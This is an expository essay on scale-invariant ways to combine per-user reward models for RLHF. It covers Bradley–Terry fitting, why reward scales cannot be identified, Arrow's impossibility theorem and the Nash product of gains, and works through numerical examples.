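# Scale-invariant rules for combining per-user reward models

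## Why learned rewards have no common unit

Developers commonly train large language models to match human preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers fit a statistical model, called the reward model, to these picks so that it can score any response, then train the language model towards responses with high scores. The standard method fits one reward model to everyone's picks. Because people disagree about what makes a response good, some researchers instead fit a separate reward model to each user, where a "user" can be a person or a group treated as one party.

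A single language model that serves all of these users needs a way to combine their rewards. Each reward model has its own arbitrary unit, so a simple sum depends on how large each user's numbers happen to be. Scale-invariant rules give the same answer whatever the units. Most of them come from bargaining theory and voting theory, and they differ considerably in which outcome they pick and whom it favours.

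### Fitting a reward to one user's choices

Take one user, one prompt and two candidate responses, y and y′. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links the user's choice to a reward function r:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any real number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give an even chance. A gap of 1 in y's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 6 gives 99.75%. Fitting the model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives a compact account. For language models, r is a neural network that takes in the prompt and the response and outputs one number. *A Survey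 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists know this as a binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options.

The sigmoid rests on an assumption about error. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that the user has a fixed utility for each response, that a random disturbance is added to each utility at the moment of choice, and that the user picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of a standard size, the result is exactly the sigmoid. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reaches the same formula by assuming a logistic distribution centred on the difference between two quality scores. In both cases, the modeller chooses the size of the disturbance and uses the same size for every user.

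### Training a policy against the reward

A policy is a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random. A language model is one, since it assigns every response a probability. Training starts from a reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. Chasing the reward without restraint tends to backfire, because the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the typical recipe: for each prompt x, choose the policy π that maximises

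E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of a response y drawn from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under π of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves weight onto responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure of a given size, in the account of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The problem has an exact solution, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write as

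π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A popular shortcut, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It does so by running this formula backwards and reading β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward, so the problem of units carries over to it.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the trained policy splits 73 to 27. Multiplying the reward by ten raises the odds to about 22,000 to 1, and multiplying β by ten as well restores the 73–27 split. For a single user, only r/β matters, and the developer tunes β anyway. Without the penalty, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which policy has the highest expected reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human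 Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method, rescaled its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over samples from the reference policy. This is harmless with one reward model, but giving several reward models the same variance determines how much one user's points count relative to another's.

### What the choices leave open

Adding 50 to a user's reward for every response to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between those rewards or the choice probabilities, so no amount of data can show whether the 50 is there. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, because the user only compares responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons determine the rewards of a fixed set of items up to one additive constant, provided that they link all the items closely enough. If a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but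 never a poem with code, it can't determine the gap between a poem's reward and a program's.

Shifting a user's reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt does little harm when a rule sums rewards, because every policy answers the same prompts and so all their expected rewards change equally. The shift matters more when a rule multiplies the rewards of different users. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, add a constant to every party's reward to keep the values positive. They note that the constant cancels from every comparison, but that a different constant may lead to a different collective policy.

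The size of the rewards is the harder matter. It helps to write the noise level into the formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ((r(y) − r(y′)) / τ)

The standard fit sets τ to 1 for everyone, but a user with rewards ten times as large and a τ ten times as large would make the same choices with the same frequencies. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves a version of this for a richer model of judgement, in which a constant factor on the score differences can be absorbed into the noise parameter. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, face the same ambiguity when they estimate the reliability of paid annotators. In their model, a choice depends only on the annotator's reliability times the reward gap, so they need a convention (rewards with mean zero and a root-mean-square of one) to separate the two factors. Their annotators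 all share one reward function, so a single convention is enough to compare them, whereas separate reward functions give each user a separate free factor.

The scale of a user's rewards can be recovered if the noise model is correct. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that unlimited comparisons reveal the size of the reward gaps when the noise has exactly this form and its level is known. They add that the result relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise. Without noise, the user always picks the response with the higher reward, and the comparisons reveal only the order. All the information about size therefore comes from the user's inconsistencies, which are a questionable measure of how much something matters to them.

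Say one user picks the formal version of a letter over the chatty one 399 times in 400, and another does so 65 times in 100. The fitted gaps are about 6 and 0.6. Perhaps the first user cares ten times as much. Or perhaps the two care equally, and the second reads in a hurry or finds the letters hard to follow. Both readings are in the literature. Shejole and colleagues treat choices close to coin-flipping as the mark of a spammer, while Aouad and colleagues describe users whose choices hardly vary as the ones who "care most strongly" or have the most informed opinion. (Whether strong feeling ought to count for more is a separate question.)

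Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network fitted to the same kind of labels would resolve this ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in a model where users also have limited attention and default answers, any candidate reward can reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly when paired with some set of defaults.

Real datasets make reward scales even less reliable. If a user picks the same response every time a pair appears, log σ(gap) keeps increasing as the gap grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this failure of Bradley–Terry fits, in which choice probabilities approach 1 and score margins grow excessively, and proposes a penalty term to counter it. The fitted gap then depends on such penalties and on when training stops. The problem is common when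 users cast few votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and three votes that don't contradict each other set no upper limit on a user's scale.

The usual test of a personal reward model would not detect a difference in scale. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) scores each user's fitted reward by pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the response the user chose also gets the higher reward. Multiplying the reward by a thousand does not change this accuracy.

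Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a reward model that adapts to each user and found that the learned rewards came out on vastly different scales. This made training harder and ruled out direct comparison between users. (Their example, rewards of 100 and 50 against 50 and 0, shows a shift, since the gap is 50 both times, but the problem they report is one of scale.) They replace the raw reward with the average probability that the user prefers a response to the others in the data, which keeps every value between 0 and 1 and improved their results in simulated control tasks. But this does not separate how strongly users feel from how consistently they choose. A consistent user's values spread out towards 0 and 1 while an erratic user's cluster around one half, so the consistent user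 still has more influence on any sum.

Economists have argued about the same problem for much longer. Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that two people seem to have no "outside thing" that both could measure in order to relate their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026) start from this remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and propose calling utilities comparable when they share a unit of measurement. In the simplest case, everyone values one more unit of some good at exactly one point of utility, whatever else they have, and that good provides the common unit. A choice between two chatbot responses involves no such good. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how a reward model can get a unit from margins set outside the choices. In general, the scale and the reward gaps cannot both be recovered, but under certain conditions they can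 be if the comparisons carry fixed margins in raw units. The reward gaps cancel around a loop of three responses, leaving the margins divided by the scale.

### One policy for several users

If every user could have a personal model, nobody would need to compare rewards across users. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be necessary or better because the system may not know which type of user it is serving, and because a broadly accepted standard may be more important than individual taste on matters of truth or safety. In Zhong and colleagues' version of this problem, each comparison is labeled with the party that made it, each party has its own Bradley–Terry reward, and the output is one collective policy.

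Fitting one reward model to everybody's pooled choices still sets an exchange rate between users' rewards, but does so implicitly. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The pooled comparisons are tied for every pair, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. Aouad and colleagues give a case with two options, where 70% of users prefer the first by 1 point and 30% prefer the second by 10. Average utility is 2.3 points higher for the second option. Yet users pick the first in about 51% of comparisons, and the pooled model ranks it higher, because users in the minority can at most choose the second option every time, however strongly they prefer it. Pooling therefore limits the influence of users with large rewards, whereas summing separately fitted rewards lets them dominate. Which method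 distorts more depends on what the large rewards mean, and that cannot be determined from users' choices.

The lack of a known exchange rate between users' rewards is a reason to use rules that do not need one. A rule is scale-invariant if its result never changes when any one user's rewards are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. An ordinal rule uses only each user's ranking of the options. Every ordinal rule is scale-invariant, since neither operation changes a ranking, but many scale-invariant rules are not ordinal. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) strongly prefer invariant methods because doubling one user's rewards may change which policy has the highest sum, even though that user's own best policy stays the same.

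An example with made-up numbers shows how serious this problem can be. It has three users and four policies. R is the reference policy, and A, B and C are candidates from preference training. Each entry is a policy's expected reward for one user, in the unit of that user's reward model.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum | Sum with user 1's rewards divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
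| R | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| A | 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **23** | 5 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 5.4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | **6** |

User 1 ranks the policies A, B, R, C, while users 2 and 3 both rank them C, B, A, R. On the plain sum, A wins with 23 points, 20 of them from user 1. Dividing user 1's rewards by ten changes the sums to 5 for A, 5.4 for B, 2.4 for R and 6 for C, so the winner is now C, the policy that user 1 likes least. No user's preferences have changed, because the smaller rewards predict the same choices if the noise level is also divided by ten. User 1's comparisons therefore fit both sets of rewards equally well. Multiplying user 1's original rewards by 0.15 instead makes B win, with 6.1 points against 6 each for A and C. Each of the three trained candidates wins under some scale factor, and the data do not determine this factor. Adding 100 to each of user 1's rewards does not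 change the winner, because it adds 100 to every sum.

The KL penalty does not correct for differences in scale among the three rewards. When a policy is trained on their sum, the exponent in the closed-form solution is (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β. Changing β scales all three rewards by the same factor, so user 1's weight relative to the others stays the same.

Within each user, some information about the strength of preferences survives. Skalse and colleagues show that a person's preferences over lotteries, which are random draws with stated probabilities, determine that person's values up to a positive factor and a shift, without any assumption about noise. User 1 is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, because 0.7 × 20 = 14, and this remains true after the division by ten. For users 2 and 3, B lies exactly halfway between R and C. A scale-invariant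 rule can use these proportions, whereas an ordinal rule uses only the rankings, in which B comes second for all three users.

Shirali and colleagues defend the sum. They prove that, under weak conditions, only an affine combination (a weighted sum plus a constant) orders responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the preference data, and they regard the plain average across user types as the natural choice. Maximising the lowest reward or the product of the rewards does not meet this requirement. Their result differs from the example above because their model assumes that all user types choose through the same σ, with the same noise level. The data then leave only a constant shift in each type's rewards undetermined, and such shifts don't change how a sum orders responses. If the noise level differs between types, each type's rewards also have an undetermined scale factor,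 which is enough to move the sum from A to C. Defending the average therefore requires assuming that a gap of a given importance produces the same rate of inconsistent answers in everyone, which is hard to believe of people who differ in patience and expertise. Refusing to compare the importance of gaps across people also has a drawback, since Caradonna and Raines trace Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, the classic result on the limits of combining rankings, to that refusal.

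## What a rule must use instead of a common unit

Scale invariance prevents a rule from relying on numbers that nobody can check. Combined with a few other conditions that most people would accept, it also excludes every rule except those that always side with the same user. The proof first shows that, under invariance, a rule's comparison of two policies can depend only on how each user ranks those two. Arrow's theorem then applies to these rankings.

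### Why two rewards carry only an order

In the four-policy example, user 1 has rewards of 20 for A and 14 for B, while users 2 and 3 have 1.5 for A and 2 for B. Dividing user 1's rewards by 6 and subtracting 4/3 turns the pair into 2 and 1. Doubling the other users' rewards and subtracting 2 turns their pairs into 1 and 2. Other factors and shifts would give other numbers. If a user's rewards satisfy u(x) > u(y), then for any two numbers a > b the map

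t → αt + β, with α = (a − b) / (u(x) − u(y)) and β = a − α · u(x)

sends u(x) to a and u(y) to b. Since α is positive, a scale-invariant rule must give the same result before and after.

A further condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) states for numerical utilities. If no user's utility for x or y differs between two situations, the collective ranking of x and y must be the same in both, even if utilities for other options differ.

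Suppose every user orders A and B the same way in two situations, but the gaps between their rewards for A and B differ. We can rescale each user's rewards in the first situation until the rewards for A and B match those in the second. The rescaling doesn't change the collective ranking, by invariance. Since the rewards for A and B now match, the collective ranking of A and B must be the same in both situations, by independence. That ranking can therefore depend only on which users prefer A and which prefer B. Brandl and Brandt (2017) give this argument in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* and credit the result to Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

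The rule ignores user 1's gap of 6 points, as it should if the gap's size is arbitrary. But it also ignores the proportions within each user's rewards, which rescaling doesn't change. For user 1, B lies 70% of the way from C to A. Calculating that proportion requires the rewards of all three policies, and independence prevents the rule from using the third when it compares the other two.

### From rankings to a dictator

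Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn users' rankings of at least three options into one collective ranking that is complete and transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z). No such rule can meet all four conditions listed in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026). The rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking must place x strictly above y (unanimity). The collective order of x and y may depend only on how users order those two (independence). No user may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) restates the theorem as saying that dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity and independence.

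A standard proof begins with a group of users for whom the rule ranks policy x above policy y when everyone in the group prefers x and everyone else prefers y. Suppose the group ranks a third policy, z, below both, in the order x, y, z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. The rule ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by unanimity, so it ranks x above z by transitivity. The users outside the group may order x and z either way, and by independence the rule's ranking of x and z depends only on how users rank those two. The rule therefore ranks x above z whenever everyone in the group does. Similar steps prove the same for every pair.

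The second half of the proof shrinks the group. All users together have this power, by unanimity. Split any group that has it into two parts and consider these rankings:

- The first part of the group ranks the policies x, y, z.
- The second part ranks them y, z, x.
- Everyone outside the group ranks them z, x, y.

The whole group prefers y to z, so the rule ranks y above z. If the rule also ranks x above z, the first part of the group gets its way alone, because nobody else prefers x to z. Otherwise, z ranks at least as high as x, so y ranks above x, which only the second part wants. In both cases, a smaller group gets its way on one pair and hence on all pairs. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single user who gets their way on every pair.

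If one user holds each of the three rankings, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that, under Arrow's other conditions, any user who can prevail on one pair against everyone else is a dictator. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) instead uses "pivotal" users, whose vote on a pair can change the result. Transitivity forces every pair to have the same single pivotal user.

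In the four-policy example, a rule that always follows user 1 picks A, and a rule that always follows user 2 or user 3 picks C. None of these dictatorships picks B, which is every user's second choice.

### Which condition to give up

One option is to weaken invariance by assuming that some comparisons between users are meaningful. Sen began this line of work. D'Aspremont and Gevers, and separately Roberts, identified the rules that each assumption allows. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for engineers who design automated systems such as power grids. It uses costs, which the table below converts to rewards. Every row also requires unanimity, independence and continuity (small changes in rewards can't reverse a strict ranking).

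| Changes in rewards that must not alter the result | What the rule may compare between users | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A separate factor and shift for each user | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| One factor for all, a separate shift for each user | Sizes of gains and losses | Weighted sums |
| One factor and one shift for all | Gains, losses and levels | The average, adjusted for inequality |
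| Any increasing transformation, the same for all | Who is worse off | With equal treatment of users, the reward of whoever holds a fixed rank, such as the worst off |

Reward models belong in the second row if all users choose with the same noise level, as Shirali and colleagues assume when they defend the average. Kulkarni and Neth cite the matching theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers, which shows that the plain sum is the only rule left once equal treatment of users is also required. If noise levels differ by unknown amounts, reward models belong in the first row.

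Maximising the lowest reward requires knowing who is worse off, though not the sizes of gains and losses, and a shift in one user's rewards can change who that is. In the four-policy example, B has the highest minimum, 2. Adding 4 to all of user 1's rewards, which no pairwise choice could reveal, raises C's minimum from 0 to 3, so C wins. Hall and colleagues advise designers to decide which comparisons they can justify before they pick a rule, and to publish that decision with the design.

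Another option is to restrict the combinations of preferences that the rule must handle, but the restriction that expected reward imposes doesn't avoid the impossibility. A policy's expected reward is an average over responses, so the rewards for two policies determine the reward for any mixture of them, which rules out some assignments of numbers to policies. Brandl and Brandt report that Mongin extended Sen's result in 1994 to lotteries ranked by expected utility, and that Kalai and Schmeidler had proved a related impossibility in 1977 for four or more basic options.

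Stronger restrictions on users' preferences do allow a consistent ranking. Majority voting gives one if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the policies lie along a line and each user likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. The four-policy example fits this pattern, with the policies in the order R, A, B, C, but a developer can't assume that the next set of users will. Brandl and Brandt also find that, for expected-utility preferences over lotteries, equal treatment and Arrow's conditions are compatible only if each user divides the basic options into two classes, good and bad. The only possible rule is then approval voting, which counts how many users find each option good. User 2 doesn't meet this condition, because rewards of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 form more than two classes.

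*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats Arrow's theorem as suggestive but not decisive for language models. It draws on Dai and Fleisig (2024), who pointed out that voting theory assumes separate candidates, whereas a model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space. This is a fair caution about scoring individual responses, where similar texts probably earn similar rewards. It applies less to choosing among a few finished policies, which are separate candidates, or among their mixtures, which Mongin's result covers.

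Few people would give up unanimity. In the example, it only requires ranking A and B above the reference policy R, since all three users prefer both to R. Without unanimity, a rule could apply a fixed ranking that ignores the users.

Transitivity is easier to question. From 1969 onwards, Sen and others weakened it and found rules without a dictator. But Brandl and Brandt describe these rules as highly objectionable, usually because they involve weaker kinds of dictatorship. Sen concluded in 1995 that some form of arbitrary power remains as long as the collective preference must have any regularity, such as the absence of cycles.

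Brandl and Brandt therefore drop transitivity and allow lotteries over the options. Some lottery is then always unbeaten, so cycles no longer prevent a choice. They prove that exactly one rule treats users equally and meets Arrow's remaining conditions. The drawback is that each user must prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to deliver the better option. User 1 would have to prefer a lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C over getting B for certain, even though the lottery's expected reward is 10.2 and B's is 14. This solution keeps independence by discarding the proportions within each user's rewards.

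A more practical reply is that a developer deploys one policy and doesn't need to rank the rest. Kulkarni and Neth distinguish rules that only choose an option from rules that rank them all, and a rule that only chooses produces no ranking that could be intransitive. But developers will also want choices to stay consistent when the menu, the list of candidate policies, changes. Contraction consistency requires that a policy chosen from a menu is still chosen after other policies are removed. Expansion consistency requires that a policy chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined.

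Sen showed in 1971 that, for finite menus, choices with both properties are equivalent to picking the best options under some relation between pairs. That relation has no cycles, so the weaker kinds of dictatorship apply again. A developer who gives up consistency to avoid them must accept that the choice between A and B can depend on whether C is on the menu.

### What a third point adds

Most rules in the following sections give up independence, so the comparison of A and B can depend on something besides the users' rewards for A and B. This can be a single additional policy, such as R, used as a baseline for measuring gains. User 1 gains 16 from A and 10 from B, a ratio of 1.6. Users 2 and 3 each gain 0.5 from A and 1 from B, a ratio of 0.5. Shifts in a user's rewards cancel in the gains and scale factors cancel in the ratios, so the ratios are the same in any unit.

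A rule can now multiply the ratios: 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. Since this is below 1, B beats A. Multiplying each policy's gains and ranking the policies by the product gives the same comparison. This is Nash welfare over gains. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, call the relaxed condition partial independence. It allows the ranking of two outcomes to depend on at most one fixed reference outcome. Under that condition, along with unanimity and continuity, the rule must be a weighted product of gains. They assume that every user prefers every available outcome to the reference, which suits a reference such as receiving no resources. C breaks this assumption because it leaves user 1 worse off than R.

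The product rule also shows why two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives must be distinguished. Arrow's version holds the set of policies fixed and changes the users' rewards for some of them. John Nash's version, from his 1950 paper on bargaining, is a form of contraction consistency. It requires that if some policies are removed while the rewards and baseline stay the same, the chosen policy must remain the choice as long as it is still available.

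The product satisfies Nash's condition but violates Arrow's. B remains the choice if the developer withdraws A or C and keeps R as the baseline. But if users 2 and 3 had rewards of −1 for R instead of 1, their gains would be 2.5 from A and 3 from B. The product of the ratios would rise to about 1.11, so A would beat B even though nobody's reward for A or B had changed. Bargaining theorists who write that Nash's solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives mean the condition about removing options, so their claim doesn't conflict with Arrow's theorem.

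Rescaling by each user's best and worst outcomes makes the comparison depend on more than one other policy. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two people have costs of 2 and 4 under outcome x, 4 and 2 under y, and 3 and 3 under z. The rule divides each person's costs by their range and adds the results. Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie. If the costs of z change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, and x wins with a total rescaled cost of 4/3 against 5/3 for y. Removing z would restore the tie. Hall and colleagues warn that someone could therefore manipulate the ranking of x and y by altering how people evaluate z. They accept departures from independence if the designer makes them deliberately and others can interpret them, as with a stated benchmark.

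### Choosing the reference object

Scale-invariant rules draw on four kinds of reference object, listed below with the decision that each one requires.

| Reference object | What takes the place of the unit | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline | Each user's gains, compared as ratios | What users would have without an agreement |
| Each user's best and worst policy | The position between the two | Which extremes count |
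| A reference distribution | The share of it that scores no higher for the user | Which responses or policies count, and how heavily |
| A menu | Users' rankings of the listed policies | Who may add policies to the list |

These decisions involve value judgements. Measuring gains from R treats the reference policy as something users can fall back on, even if it already serves some of them better than others. Scaling every user's rewards to the same range makes one user's mild preference between two styles of greeting count as much as another's need for correct medical information. A reference distribution gives more influence to the kinds of responses it contains more of. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random person prefers it to a response drawn from such a distribution, and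 adding near-copies of an answer can change the resulting ranking. With a menu, the developer who trains the candidate policies excludes all others from consideration.

A developer who uses one of these rules chooses a reference object instead of a scale for each user, and that choice can decide whom the policy favours. This is worthwhile if the developer can justify the object in a way that they couldn't justify a scale factor. For example, a baseline might be the model that users already have.

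Caradonna and Raines show that three rules are all sums in some common unit and differ only in the unit: the plain sum, the sum after giving every user's utilities the same range, and the product of gains over a shared worst outcome. For lotteries, the unit can be any fixed shift of probability that every user welcomes. The developer divides each user's rewards by what that user gains from the shift, then adds the results.

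In the four-policy example, moving from R to B gains the users 10, 1 and 1. Dividing each user's rewards by their gain gives totals of 5 for A, 5.4 for B and 6 for C, so C wins. Moving from R to an even mixture of A and C gains them 6, 1.25 and 1.25. Dividing by these gains instead gives about 5.7 for A, 5.5 for B and 4.8 for C, so A wins. All three users gain from both shifts, and rescaling any user's rewards changes neither result. Caradonna and Raines conclude that when several units are possible, choosing between them requires further economic or moral grounds.

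## The product of gains over a baseline

The Nash rule takes a baseline value dᵢ for each user i, subtracts it from the user's expected reward Vᵢ(π) under a policy π, and multiplies the resulting gains. Among the policies that leave no user below the baseline, it picks the one with the largest product:

maximise (V₁(π) − d₁) · (V₂(π) − d₂) · … · (Vₙ(π) − dₙ), with Vᵢ(π) ≥ dᵢ for every user i

The restriction is necessary because two losses multiply to a positive number. Gains of 10, −2 and −2 have a product of 40, although two of the three users lose. The rule also needs at least one policy from which everyone gains. Otherwise every permitted policy has a product of zero, and the rule ranks them all equally.

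With the reference policy R as the baseline, the four-policy example gives these gains:

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1 | **10** |
| C | −4 | 2 | 2 | not permitted |

B wins. Dividing user 1's rewards by ten divides every product by ten, so B still wins.

A developer who can randomise can get a slightly larger product. C on its own leaves user 1 below the baseline, but a lottery can include a small chance of C and still keep user 1 above it. If the lottery picks B with probability p and C otherwise, user 1 gains 14p − 4 and the other two gain 2 − p each. The product (14p − 4)(2 − p)² is largest at p = 6/7, where the gains are 8, 8/7 and 8/7 and the product is about 10.4. Adding some chance of A or R would lower it.

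### Nash's axioms and the proof

The rule comes from economics. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated bargaining between two people as a game from which both can gain, and derived the outcome from a few general assumptions. A solution, in this theory, assigns one outcome to every combination of a baseline and a convex set of possible outcomes (a set that contains every mixture of its members). In the language of policies, the four axioms are:

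- **Scale invariance.** Rescaling one user's rewards and baseline together doesn't change the chosen policy.
- **Efficiency.** No available policy makes one user better off without making another worse off.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the users leaves the set of available gains unchanged, all users gain equally.
- **Contraction consistency.** Removing other policies while keeping the baseline doesn't change the choice.

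Only the product of gains satisfies all four, and this holds for any number of users. The four-policy example shows how the proof works.

Because the rule is scale-invariant, we can first measure each user's rewards from the baseline and divide them by that user's gain under the winning lottery, which is 8 for user 1 and 8/7 for the others. In these units, the lottery gives every user 1. A gives 2, 7/16 and 7/16, B gives 5/4, 7/8 and 7/8, and C gives −1/2, 7/4 and 7/4.

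Second, the users' gains sum to 2.875 under A and to 3 under B, C and the lottery. No available policy can have a sum above 3. If one did, with gains x₁, x₂ and x₃, shifting a small probability ε from the winning lottery to that policy would change each user's gain from 1 to 1 + ε(xᵢ − 1). The product would then change by about ε(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3), which is positive, so the lottery would not have had the largest product.

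Third, a larger set contains every combination of gains totalling 3 or less, down to some very low floor. Swapping users leaves this set unchanged, so symmetry requires equal gains, and efficiency requires a total of 3. The solution for the larger set is therefore a gain of 1 for each user.

The last step shrinks the set back to the available policies. The smaller set still contains the point where everyone gains 1, so by contraction consistency that point remains the solution. Converting back to the original units gives the lottery that picks B with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7.

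The second step relies on lotteries because it moves slightly from one policy towards another. Efficiency is the least demanding of the four axioms, and it can be replaced by the weaker condition that every user gains something.

Contraction consistency has attracted the most criticism. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different rule from a different set of four axioms. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) proposes a weaker version of the axiom for cases in which the outcome should reflect the players' bargaining power. It adds that the criticism no longer holds when a welfare function is given from outside, and that scale invariance then becomes questionable. A developer with several reward models fits neither case, because nobody is bargaining and the lack of a common unit means that no welfare function is available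 to begin with.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived the rule both from axioms and from a model of negotiation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a later model in which two players take turns making offers. As the players become more patient, the advantage of moving first disappears and the agreed split approaches Nash's solution. Users of a shared language model don't make each other offers, so this result supports the rule only as a prediction of what patient negotiators would accept.

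### Ranking policies by the product

Nash's axioms concern the choice of a single outcome. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, use the product as a welfare function that evaluates every alternative. They assume an alternative, the "origin", that is one of the worst states for everybody, and prove that the product of gains over it satisfies several rationality criteria.

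In the previous section, a rule that had to ignore both the factor and the shift in each user's rewards became a dictatorship. Fixing the baseline changes this result because only the factors remain arbitrary. If all gains are positive, we can take their logarithms, and multiplying a user's gains by c adds log c to that user's logarithms. A scale-invariant ranking must therefore stay the same when we add any constant to any user's logarithms.

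Suppose two policies rank equally. The step from one to the other, measured in logarithms, must then be neutral from any starting point. Half the step must also be neutral, because if it were an improvement, taking it twice would be too. With continuity, this makes the sets of equally good policies flat and parallel, so the ranking follows a weighted sum of logarithms. Unanimity rules out negative weights, and equal treatment makes the weights equal. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the ranking follows the product of the gains. Tsui and Weymark published a general version of this result in 1997, and Shilov and colleagues' weighted product belongs to the same family.

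Zhong and colleagues place the product in a wider family of welfare functions for positive values vₘ of M parties:

W(v) = (average of vₘ^α)^(1/α), with α ≤ 1

The formula gives the plain average at α = 1, approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 0, and approaches the lowest value as α falls towards minus infinity. The geometric mean ranks policies exactly as the product does, and it is the only member of the family whose ranking does not depend on the arbitrary unit chosen for each party's values. Moulin also arrives at three main candidates from axioms for welfare functions: the sum, a rule that favours the worst off, and the product.

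### The exchange rate inside the rule

The inequality in the second step of the proof has another use. For any available policy with gains x₁, x₂ and x₃,

x₁/8 + 7x₂/8 + 7x₃/8 ≤ 3

and the winning lottery reaches 3. It therefore maximises a weighted sum of the users' gains, with weights of 1/8, 7/8 and 7/8. Each weight is one divided by the user's own gain. One point for user 2 counts as much as seven points for user 1.

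The Nash rule still uses an exchange rate between users, which it calculates from their gains. If we divide user 1's rewards by ten, their gain falls to 0.8 and their weight rises to 5/4, which cancels the change. The developer never has to supply the rate, but anyone who objects to an exchange rate of seven to one can still object to the rule.

The weights alone don't settle the choice, because with weights of 1/8, 7/8 and 7/8, policies B and C and every mixture of them tie at a total weighted gain of 3. Only the 6/7 mixture also gives each user the same weighted gain, 1. In 1969, Lloyd Shapley built a theory of comparing utilities on solutions that have both the largest total and equal shares when measured in the right units. A utilitarian and an egalitarian would agree on such a solution, but the units have no justification outside the calculation that produced them.

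Because the rule multiplies gains, its standard of fairness is that equal percentage changes in gains count equally. Raising user 1's gain by 1% makes up for lowering user 2's gain by 1%, although the first change is 0.08 points and the second is about 0.011. Each point therefore counts more for a user who has gained little, and pushing anyone close to the baseline greatly lowers the product.

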